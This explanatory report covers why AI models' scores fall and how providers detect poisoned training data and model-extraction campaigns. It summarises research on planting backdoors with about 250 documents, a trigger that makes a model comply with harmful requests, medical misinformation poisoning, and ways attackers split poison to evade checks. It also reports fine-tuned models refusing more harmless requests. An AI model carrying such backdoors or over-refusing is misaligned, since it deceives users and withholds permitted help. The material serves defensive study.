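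*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), by the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reports no single large fault that explains complaints of a steady decline. It attributes the complaints to a combination of smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged.

Deliberate changes can also look like faults. The log-probability study by Chauvin and colleagues mentions three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a version of the Grok chatbot with altered instructions. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. A falling score would not have shown which of these was the cause, and it can't by itself show that someone has poisoned the training data.

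### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A model's test score can also fall when the model has only changed how it responds. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. Some readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was losing its abilities.

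An earlier version of the study used 500 prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". A model that always answers "prime" gets a perfect score on a list of primes even if it can't recognise them. If its usual answer changes to "composite", its score on that list collapses even though it has lost no skill.

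Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task. The 84% in the revised study suggests that the March version of GPT-4 could do better than guess, at least on some numbers. The results may differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognise. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-4's performance fell partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked to.

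The earlier version of the study also reported a decline in programming. It counted an answer as correct only if the whole answer ran as a program. The June version of GPT-4 tended to add text around its code, so its answers failed even when the code might have been right.

Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. Customers may suffer whether a model has lost an ability or only changed its behaviour, because software that runs the model's answers directly will fail if they suddenly contain explanations. A provider can often correct a change in behaviour with new instructions or a little more training, but may need to return to an earlier version of the model to recover a lost ability.

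To find out which has happened, the provider can balance the correct answers in its test, run the code separately from the text around it, and try several wordings of each prompt. If a small change in wording restores the old score, the model still has the ability.

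## When does poisoned training data cause a visible decline, and when does it not?

Whether a performance baseline reveals poisoned training data depends mainly on how many ordinary questions the attacker wants the model to get wrong. General degradation targets many, a backdoor targets few or none, and poisoning aimed at a single topic falls in between.

| Attacker's aim | Overall score | Scores by topic | What else can help |
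|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model useless | Falls | Fall on most topics | Rejecting examples that lower accuracy |
| Spread false answers on one topic | Barely changes | Fall only if the tests cover that topic | Checking answers against trusted facts |
| Plant a backdoor | Barely changes | Barely change | Searching for triggers, recording where data came from |

### Systems that learn from their users

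Poisoning is most likely to cause a gradual decline in a system that keeps retraining on what people send it, because an attacker can add a little harmful material each time. Spam filters are a simple example, since an organisation may retrain its filter every week on the latest mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked a popular free filter called SpamBayes, which labels each message as legitimate, spam or unsure. For every word, SpamBayes calculates

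spam score = (share of spam with the word) / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

It then adjusts the scores of words it has rarely seen and combines the scores of the most telling words in a message.

A dictionary attack fills spam with tens of thousands of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to reject genuine mail. The organisation correctly labels these messages as spam. Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a client's surname appears in ten of the legitimate messages and none of the spam. The surname's spam score is 0. If 100 attack messages containing the surname then enter the training set, it appears in about 2% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.91.

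Nelson and colleagues wrote the messages for their most practical attack on a spam filter using the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of online discussions. When these messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An attacker who added ten messages a week would need about ten weeks to reach that level, and the filter would probably get slightly worse each week.

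A baseline would show this decline if the organisation tested each new version on the same trusted messages. The test should include spam as well as legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues tried a defence that adjusts the filter's thresholds after each retraining. It stopped the filter from labelling any legitimate mail as spam, but it also made the filter label almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mail. An organisation that counted only legitimate messages in the spam folder would have thought the filter was working well.

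### Rejecting examples that do harm

Retraining on the attacker's messages and then measuring the damage is a slow way to find out about an attack. Nelson and colleagues proposed a check called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each message before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from mail that the organisation already holds.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
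3. Count how many more of the test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five different random draws and average the results.
5. Reject the new message if it does too much harm.

Adding one message has a measurable effect here because the training set is small. That message makes up nearly 5% of what the filter learns from, but it would hardly matter among 10,000 messages.

Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack message reduced the number of correctly recognised legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values separates the two groups perfectly. But with only 120 ordinary messages, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence.

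The figure of 4.4 is large because each test set contained only about 25 legitimate messages. An attack message whose harm falls below this figure looks the same as ordinary spam that happens to do some harm. An attacker could therefore divide the dictionary among ten messages, so that each affects only a tenth of the words. This would take about ten times as many messages to do the same damage, but each one would be more likely to pass.

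The same weakness is worse in larger models. Suppose 500 poisoned examples lower a model's score by 5 percentage points, and each contributes equally. One example then lowers the score by 0.01 points, but on a test of 500 questions the score can't change by less than 0.2 points, so checking each example individually would accept all 500. The provider can instead test examples in groups, such as everything from one contributor, but an attacker with many accounts can divide the examples among them. Training a large model twice for every group would also be far too expensive, so the provider would have to use a smaller model and hope that it reacts the same way.

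RONI also failed against a focused attack, in which the attacker tries to make the filter block a particular message. For example, a company might try to block a rival's bid by sending spam that contains the names of the rival's products and staff. In tests with 20 target messages, 300 attack messages changed the label of 60% of the targets, even though the attacker had guessed only 30% of the words in each. The attack messages passed RONI's check because they had little effect on how the filter classified other mail. A performance baseline would miss the attack for the same reason, unless the test set contained something like the rival's bid.

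### False answers on one topic

Attackers can also target a single topic in a language model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used public collection of training text, by replacing a tiny share of it with medical misinformation written by a language model. Models trained on the corrupted text were more likely to spread medical errors, but did as well as clean models on the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that researchers commonly use for medical models.

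Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes a test in which researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%. The text was easy to produce, and the team generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours.

The benchmarks probably missed the damage because they cover so much of medicine that a large decline on one topic can barely change the total score. If ten of 500 questions concern vaccines, a model that fails five more of them loses one percentage point overall. Benchmark questions also tend to be multiple choice, whereas misinformation may appear only when the model writes a longer answer.

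A provider could measure harmful content directly by having experts grade the model's answers to open questions about vaccines. The number of answers needed depends on whether the 4.8% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. Suppose 10% of the clean model's answers are harmful. A relative increase would raise the rate to about 10.5%, and the provider would need about 35,000 graded answers for the difference to reach three standard errors. If the rate rose by 4.8 percentage points, about 350 would be enough. In both cases, the provider has to choose vaccines as a topic before knowing that anyone has targeted them.

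Alber and colleagues propose checking each answer against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. This check flagged 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the true positive rate and precision, so these figures imply a precision of about 80%, or roughly one wrong flag in five. Precision would be lower in ordinary use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. The check works only in fields that have such a trusted database, but it can be used without knowing how the false claim got into the model.

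The study doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a commercial model in this way, because the researchers altered the data themselves. Carew, who summarised the work for physicians, also lists the use of a single training dataset as a significant limitation. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a clinical review from 2026, nevertheless cites the study's finding about benchmarks as evidence that benchmark performance can't serve as the main sign of safety. The review recommends that developers and health systems also test models with deliberate misinformation and compare the models' answers with biomedical databases.

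### Backdoors from 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models difficult to poison. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns).

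Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended with several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data. They measured the backdoor by how much the trigger raised the perplexity (improbability) of the model's text. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

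With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor affects ordinary scores by using a different backdoor, which made an existing model called Pythia switch from English to German after the trigger. With this backdoor, the model's scores on eight standard tests changed by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points. The largest change was on a logic test, where the researchers' own score for the clean model already differed from the published score by 1.5 points. A change of this size would have looked like chance variation when compared with a baseline.

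A model can also decline for reasons that have nothing to do with the poison. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a Llama model further training on 1,000 examples, of which 100 taught it to comply with harmful requests if they contained a trigger. For comparison, they trained another copy on 1,000 examples without any poison. The first three rows show correct answers to 100 questions each, and the last shows how often the model refused harmless requests that looked harmful:

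| Test | Original model | Further training without poison | Further training with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Hard science questions | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

On the easy science questions, the poisoned model scored 20 points lower than the original, while the model without poison scored 45 points lower. A provider that compared only the poisoned model with the original might wrongly blame the poison for the decline. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned set was more varied and so preserved more of the model's abilities. They also attribute part of the decline to a change in behaviour, because both models often explained an answer when the test required a single letter. The poisoned model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the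 trigger, which none of these scores would have revealed.

The experiments don't show whether such a backdoor would survive in a finished product. After initial training on web text, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues imitated this stage by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia the training cut it almost to zero. But the training targeted the behaviour the researchers had planted, and a real developer might not know which behaviour to target. Earlier studies that Souly and colleagues review found that only some backdoors persist through later training.

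The backdoors were also simple. Planting one that makes a coding agent steal data only in certain circumstances might take more examples. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the number of documents needed may not stay constant for much larger models.

### Finding the cause of a decline

When a model's score falls, the provider has to find out whether poisoned data is responsible. It makes sense to begin with the cheapest explanations to check:

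1. **Rerun the frozen tests.** The provider gives the same questions to the old and new versions several times, with the same settings. If the gap disappears, the alarm was probably due to chance. If a user has reported a harmful answer, the provider adds that user's exact prompt to the tests, since it may contain a trigger.
2. **Rule out faults in the service.** The provider runs the stored model separately from the systems that serve customers. If it scores normally there, the training data isn't to blame. The provider should also switch off any web search or document retrieval. The 2026 clinical review warns that hostile instructions in a retrieved page can alter a model's behaviour, and considers this often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for tools that retrieve documents.
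3. **Compare checkpoints.** Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If the decline persists once it has begun, the provider can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the fall, and so on. With 64 checkpoints, about six tests are enough to locate it.
4. **Retrain without the suspect batches.** The provider returns to a checkpoint from before the decline and repeats the training without the suspect data. If the score recovers, that data probably caused the fall.
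5. **Trace the responsible examples.** The provider searches the suspect data for the examples that produced the bad behaviour, and then looks up who supplied them.

The third step can point to the wrong data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the poison was scattered throughout training, and the backdoor began to work only after the model had trained on enough of it. The batch just before a sudden change may therefore contain only the last few of several hundred poisoned documents. The provider can use those documents to learn what the poison looks like, then search earlier batches for similar text.

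The fourth step needs a control, because leaving out any data changes a model a little. The provider should also retrain the model without an equal number of randomly chosen batches and compare the two results. If the score recovers in both cases, the suspect batches weren't the cause. Even if it recovers only without the suspect batches, that doesn't prove an attack, since a careless supplier can also deliver bad data.

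### Tracing the responsible examples

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method for the last step. It starts from one input that a classifier got wrong because of poisoning, and it needs access to the model and all of its training data. It then narrows down the data as follows:

1. For each training example, it estimates how the model's parameters would change if the model had not learned from that example.
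2. It divides the examples into two groups, so that those with similar effects are together.
3. It makes a copy of the model forget one group, by training the copy to give no preference to any answer for those examples.
4. It shows the copy the misclassified input. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model was, the forgotten group is innocent and the method discards it.
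5. It repeats the process with the remaining examples until it can't divide or discard any more.

The fourth step gives a clear signal. In one test on small photographs, the original model's loss on the wrong answer averaged 0.09, which corresponds to about 91% confidence in that answer. That confidence rose to about 98% after the model unlearned a clean group of training data and fell to about 0.1% after it unlearned a poisoned one.

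Working with groups avoids the weakness of checks like RONI. Shan and colleagues note that a poisoning attack needs a critical mass of examples, and that each one's contribution is small and hard to measure. They also tried influence functions, an established way to estimate the effect of a single training example. On the small photographs, this method achieved less than 69% precision and recall (the share of poisoned examples it found). On a collection of 1.3 million images, it had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

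The new method was both faster and more accurate. These are some of its results on one graphics processor:

| Attack | Training examples | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses as a trigger for face recognition | 762 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Yellow square added to small photographs | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Small photographs altered to misclassify one image | 50,000 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
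| Malware detector taught to trust certain features | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |
| Small patch added to faces | 2.6 million | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |

Precision matters because a false positive can lead to a false accusation. In the test with yellow squares, about 5,000 of the 50,000 photographs were poisoned. The method flagged roughly 4,970 photographs, of which about 25 were clean. The poisoned examples it missed tended to be ineffective. When the researchers removed the missed examples from the eyeglasses attack and reran it, the attack's success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed an equal number at random.

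An attacker can try to make poisoned examples affect the model in the same way as innocent ones. For the patch on faces, this lowered precision by less than four percentage points but cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, so poison that is harder to trace also seems less useful to the attacker.

These results come from image classifiers and a malware detector, and it is unclear how well the method would work on a language model. The method took about 80 minutes per million faces. At that rate, a billion documents would take about 55 days on one processor, and a large language model would need much more computation for each document. The tests also often used a lot of poison, 10% of the data in several attacks, whereas 250 poisoned documents can be a tiny share of a language model's training data.

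Shan and colleagues' method may also work less well on text from the web, which covers some subjects far more than others. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar method for models that many participants train together without pooling their data. It also reports that Shan and colleagues' method performs less well when the training data is unbalanced.

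Tracing also has to start from an observed failure, so it can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

### Checks before and after training

Since many kinds of poisoning leave ordinary scores intact, a provider needs checks that don't depend on a decline. The most basic is to keep provenance records, which list the source, supplier, date and cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text) of each document or batch. Without these records, tracing can identify bad examples but not where they came from. The hash also helps if an attacker breaks into a server after the provider has screened the data but before training begins, a problem that Shan and colleagues mention.

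Knowing where training data came from doesn't make it trustworthy. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that developers collect from Wikipedia. The manipulated text would make up about 0.27% of one common training dataset, more than 1,600 times the share that was enough to plant a backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model.

The provider can also check contributors' behaviour against a baseline of user activity before it trains on their data. This can catch poison that looks harmless in a test of the model. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, for example, when 204 attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other messages combined, so the average attack message was over 300 times as long as an ordinary one. A simple check of message length would have stopped them, though Nelson and colleagues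 note that an attacker could adjust the messages to avoid it.

If Souly and colleagues' result holds more widely, the limit for each contributor should be a fixed number of examples, not a percentage of the dataset. If a provider collects ten million examples from users and limits each contributor to 0.1% of them, one person can supply 10,000, or 40 times the 250 that were enough in the experiments. With a limit of five examples per account, an attacker would need 50 accounts to supply 250. The provider would then have to recognise that those accounts belong together, and could use the same methods as for extraction campaigns.

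Finally, the provider can search for triggers. It can look for strange or improbable phrases in the data or in users' prompts, but Souly and colleagues warn that this may raise many false alarms because real text is full of anomalies. It can also try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. Shan and colleagues tested a tool that does this, Neural Cleanse, and used its results to search the training data. This worked well for patches on images, with a precision of at least 91%, but the tool found no trigger in the eyeglasses and malware attacks.

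Triggers in text can be even harder to find because they don't have to be fixed phrases. Researchers have built backdoors that respond to a sentence structure, a writing style or a reference to events after the model's release. Souly and colleagues also describe a method that teaches a model to respond to a secret prompt that never appears in its training data. Searching the data for that prompt would find nothing, so the provider would also have to test the finished model.

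## Why can an accurate detector raise mostly false alarms?

Attackers are usually rare, so a detector that wrongly flags only a tiny share of honest customers can still flag more of them than attackers. Suppose that 1,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts belong to an extraction campaign, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.3% of the other accounts, the false positive rate that Liu and colleagues measured for traffic windows. It would flag 900 of the campaign's accounts and 2,997 honest ones.

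| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign accounts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent accounts | 2,997 | 996,003 | 999,000 |
| Total | 3,897 | 996,103 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 3,897 alerts are real, so precision is 23%. The detector's 99.7% accuracy means little, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9% of accounts.

If the campaign has only 100 accounts, the detector catches 90 of them and flags about 3,000 innocent ones. Precision falls to 2.9%, although the detector hasn't changed. The general rule is

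odds that a flagged account is an attacker's = (attackers / innocent accounts) × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

Here the last ratio is 90 / 0.3 = 300. With 1,000 campaign accounts, an alert raises the odds from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 3.3. With 100, an alert raises the odds to only about 1 to 33.

Catching more attackers would improve precision far less than lowering the false positive rate. If the detector caught all 1,000 campaign accounts, precision would rise from 23% to 25%. If it still caught 900 but had a false positive rate of 0.03%, precision would be 75%.

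A provider would probably run the test every day, which would produce about 90,000 false alerts in 30 days. If each day's result were independent of the others, 8.6% of innocent accounts (1 − 0.997³⁰), or about 86,000 customers, would be flagged at least once.

The results aren't independent, because customers' habits persist. A firm that sends thousands of similar prompts on Monday will probably do so on Tuesday. In the extreme case, the detector would flag the same 2,997 accounts every day, and the share would stay at 0.3%. The true share lies somewhere between these figures. The more the alerts repeat, the fewer customers they affect, but those customers will have trouble repeatedly unless the provider records that it has already checked them.

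### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this reasoning well known in computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy without considering how rare its target is.

Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write a million audit records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each affects ten records. If the detector examines records in blocks of ten, it judges 100,000 events a day, of which two are real. Even if it catches both, its precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate:

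| False positive rate per event | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms rather than its ability to recognise intrusions. A provider should therefore compare the number of false alarms with the number of attacks it expects, rather than the number of events it examines. In this office, the false positive rate had to be below 1 in 100,000. In the published test results Axelsson checked, the anomaly detectors' rates were at least ten times too high, although a few other systems came close to the required rate.

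The required rate depends on what counts as an event. Axelsson acknowledged that someone who uses a stolen identity might leave many more traces than ten records. Model extraction can also leave many traces. In the example above, campaign accounts are 0.1% of all accounts, but if each sends 100 times as many requests as an average customer, they send about 9% of all requests. The base rate is therefore much higher if the detector classifies batches of requests instead of accounts, so a higher error rate per case is acceptable.

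### Why detectors do worse in operation than in papers

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators rarely used the anomaly detectors that did well in research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to past examples than at finding meaningful exceptions. They also gave several reasons specific to intrusion detection, though most also apply to AI services.

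A provider that suspends the wrong company can stop that company's work for a day, which is far more harm than a shop does by recommending the wrong book. Normal traffic also varies enormously. Language-model traffic varies at least as much as the network traffic that Sommer and Paxson discussed, because customers can ask about anything and their habits change with every new tool.

Of their reasons, the semantic gap is probably the most important for AI providers. This is the difference between finding that an activity is unusual and knowing what it means. Because of it, a detector can't tell a permitted collection of graded answers from a forbidden one.

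The shortage of realistic test data mainly affects outside researchers, who have no public record of commercial prompts with the attacks labelled. A provider has its own traffic and confirmed campaigns to test on. However, it has confirmed only the campaigns it caught, so a detector may perform better on those than on the ones the provider missed.

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to aim each detector at a narrow, well-defined threat. A provider, for example, could look for customers who are collecting hidden reasoning instead of for unusual customers in general.

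### What a published rate refers to

The 0.3% false-alarm rate in the opening example comes from a test on windows of 1,500 queries, so it applies to each window rather than each account. An account that sends a million queries a month fills about 667 windows and would trigger two false alarms a month on average, while an account that sends 1,500 queries a month would trigger one about every 28 years. Nearly all the false alarms would fall on the heaviest users, who are often the provider's best customers.

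The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is estimated from only about six false alarms. If the 2,100 windows had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.6%, which would put precision between 13% and 46% in the example with 1,000 campaign accounts. The windows weren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. In the contamination test, the same detector had a false-alarm rate of 1.1% with a clean reference set, which would reduce precision in the example to under 8%.

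Summary scores can hide these differences. Liu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the true positive rate and the share of legitimate cases that the detector doesn't flag. It gives both equal weight, as if half of all cases were attacks. Their own detector scored 95.1%, and Mahalanobis distance scored 87.4%. But if one case in 1,000 is an attack, only about 23% of their detector's alarms would be real attacks, and about 0.6% of those from Mahalanobis distance.

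### Legitimate users who resemble attackers

Some false alarms are due to chance, and more data makes them rarer. Others occur because an honest customer behaves as an attacker would. More data only strengthens the evidence that such a customer is unusual.

| Legitimate user | What they do | Signal they trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation researcher | Puts thousands of test questions into one template | Near-identical prompts |
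| Maker of synthetic data | Requests thousands of examples of one kind of text | High volume on a narrow subject |
| Company with a batch job | Processes a month's documents in one night | Sudden jump in volume, constant rate, unusual hours |
| Reseller | Sends many customers' requests through a few accounts | Shared payment card, many languages and unrelated people |
| Traveller | Signs in from abroad, perhaps on a new phone | New country and device |
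| User of privacy tools | Hides their address behind a shared one | Country that doesn't match the card, address with a bad reputation |

Researchers who evaluate models are especially hard to separate from attackers. Liu and colleagues' detector always caught one attack that put questions from SQuAD, a standard reading benchmark, into a fixed template. A researcher measuring how well a model reads may send the same questions in a similar template. The test counted such queries only as attacks, so its false positive rate doesn't include these researchers.

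Users who generate synthetic data are a different problem, because they may actually train a model on the answers. A hospital might ask for 10,000 invented patient letters to train a small program that sorts its mail. The provider's terms determine whether this is allowed.

Privacy tools can make a customer appear to break a rule. A virtual private network (VPN) relays a user's traffic through another computer, often in another country. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban. A customer in a supported country could appear to do this if their VPN used a computer in an unsupported one.

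An average false positive rate hides how unevenly false alarms are spread across users. Suppose that 5,000 of the million accounts belong to legitimate users who behave like attackers, and the detector flags half of them. These 2,500 false alarms add only 0.25 percentage points to the overall rate, but each of these users has a 50% chance of being flagged.

### Wrongful suspensions in 2025 and 2026

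Several companies have admitted or reversed mistakes. For example, on 18 April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a Latin American financial technology company. According to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*, Anthropic cited "a high volume of signals" but did not specify them. It restored access more than 15 hours after Belo's technology chief complained publicly. He said the suspension was apparently a false positive.

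According to the notice Belo received, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic's staff had reviewed the automated signals and confirmed the system's findings. If they did, human review did not prevent the error. Reviewers who see only the signals that triggered an alert may be unable to discover an innocent cause.

That month Anthropic also suspended Peter Steinberger, who created the agent platform OpenClaw, over "suspicious signals" and reinstated him within hours. Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours* reports that he had been trying to get a Claude feature to work with OpenClaw. Anthropic did not explain the suspension, and it had restricted the use of Claude through such platforms a few days earlier, so it isn't clear that the detector made a mistake.

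The clearest case is Google's suspension of Noah Dunnagan, a software developer who lost access to his account on 28 November 2026 while trying to verify his identity for Antigravity, Google's coding tool. TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake* reports that Google suggested in its message that a program or bot might have created the account. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension a mistake by systems that look for hijacked accounts. Google said his use of its AI products had played no part.

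ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026) reports that Dunnagan's account had been inactive for some time and that he thought activating a trial offer had set off the fraud detection. His explanation is plausible because an account that suddenly claims something of value after a long period of inactivity fits the pattern of a hijacking, even when the owner has simply returned to try a new product.

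NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?* reprints a statement in which Google wrote that false positives are rare. They may be rare for a typical user, but that doesn't show how many of the suspensions are mistaken. If a service with a billion accounts wrongly suspended one in a million, 1,000 accounts would be affected. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sharpens Suspension Accuracy and Speeds Up Appeals for Advertisers* (2025) reports that Google had cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by more than 80%, but that figure doesn't show how many remained.

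Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appealed bans but only 0.4% of all bans. In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts. No AI Lockout, a campaign site, repeats Anthropic's figures of 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for that period, a success rate of 3.3%. The rate was about 4% in the second half of 2024, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

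The true share of bans in early 2026 that were mistaken could be well above 0.4%, because many innocent people may never have appealed. It is probably below 11%, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal than people who run thousands of fake accounts. The bans cover every kind of violation, not just extraction or account theft. These figures are not enough to calculate a false positive rate, which would require the number of innocent accounts that Anthropic examined.

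### What false alarms do to analysts

If each of the 3,897 daily alerts in the opening example takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes about 650 hours, enough to occupy 81 analysts on eight-hour shifts.

False alarms may also affect how well analysts work. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, asked volunteers at a US university to play junior security analysts. Each volunteer decided which of 50 alarms to pass to a senior colleague. The alarms were about users who had signed in from two cities in less time than the journey should take, and came from a collection that Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, had derived from the university's security systems. VPNs, mobile devices, cloud servers and barely possible journeys caused the false alarms.

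Half the alarms were false for 25 of the volunteers, and 86% were false for another 26. None of them knew which group they were in or learned whether their decisions were right.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms among the 50 | 25 | 7 |
| Real alarms passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of the alarms passed on (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions (average) | 75% | 76% |
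| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The base rate alone could explain most of the drop in precision, because volunteers who see more false alarms will pass on more of them even if their judgement is no worse. The average scores imply that the group with fewer false alarms passed on about 78% of real alarms and 28% of false ones. If that group had judged the other set in the same way, its precision would have been about 31%, close to the other group's 33%.

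The loss of speed is better evidence that people worked differently. Volunteers took an average of 21.4 seconds per alarm when most were false, compared with 15.6 seconds when half were. Layman and Roden suggest that the volunteers may have seen too few real alarms to learn what one looks like.

The experiment did not find that false alarms made people miss more attacks, but it was poorly suited to detecting such an effect. There were only seven real alarms, so each miss changed a volunteer's score by 14 percentage points. Every session lasted less than an hour, which is too short to show how months of false alarms affect an analyst. Layman and Roden cite an earlier study of malicious email in which people got worse at detection, but only when 99% of the messages were harmless. If a provider were looking for 100 campaign accounts in a million, 97% of its alerts would be false, which is close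 to that level.

Axelsson expected operators to lose faith much sooner. Based on studies of power stations and factories, he thought most people would treat every alarm with extreme scepticism even if only half were false.

### Requiring a second signal

A provider can reduce false alarms by acting only when an account triggers two different signals. Suppose the second signal is a payment card shared with several other accounts, found in 80% of campaign accounts but only 1% of innocent ones. If the two signals are independent, requiring both removes 99% of the false alerts. This leaves 720 real alerts and 30 false ones, so precision rises from 23% to 96%. However, the provider misses 180 campaign accounts that the first signal alone would have caught.

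The gain is much smaller if innocent customers who trigger one signal also tend to trigger the other. A reseller, for example, may have both repetitive prompts and a shared card. The table shows how precision depends on the share of falsely flagged accounts that also have the second signal:

| Falsely flagged accounts with the second signal | False alerts left | Precision with 1,000 campaign accounts | Precision with 100 |
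|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 30 | 96% | 71% |
| 10% | 300 | 71% | 19% |
| 20% | 599 | 55% | 11% |
| 50% | 1,499 | 32% | 5% |

Signals are more likely to be independent if they have different causes. The three signals the US agencies recommend all measure heavy use, so a company that runs a large batch job from a new subscription could trigger all three. The content of queries and the method of payment are a better pair, though even these can be related, as they are among resellers.

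Waiting for the same signal to appear twice is a weaker remedy, because a customer with unusual habits will probably trigger the test both times. If daily results were independent, only about nine of the 999,000 innocent accounts would trigger it on two particular days, but the actual number will probably be higher.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting time as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless.

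The provider can measure how strongly two signals are related by checking how many past false alarms had both. It needs to use false alarms because the relationship may be quite different among ordinary accounts that trigger neither signal.

### Separate thresholds for different customers

If most false alarms come from one type of customer, the provider can set a higher threshold for that type. For example, if 2,500 of the 2,997 false alerts come from a group of 50,000 accounts that run automated jobs, the false positive rate in that group is 5%. A higher threshold that cuts the rate to 0.5% would leave 250 false alerts in the group and 747 in total.

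The detector also misses more attackers at the higher threshold. If 300 of the 1,000 campaign accounts are in the automated group, and the detection rate in that group falls from 90% to 60%, the detector catches 810 campaign accounts instead of 900. Precision still rises from 23% to 52%.

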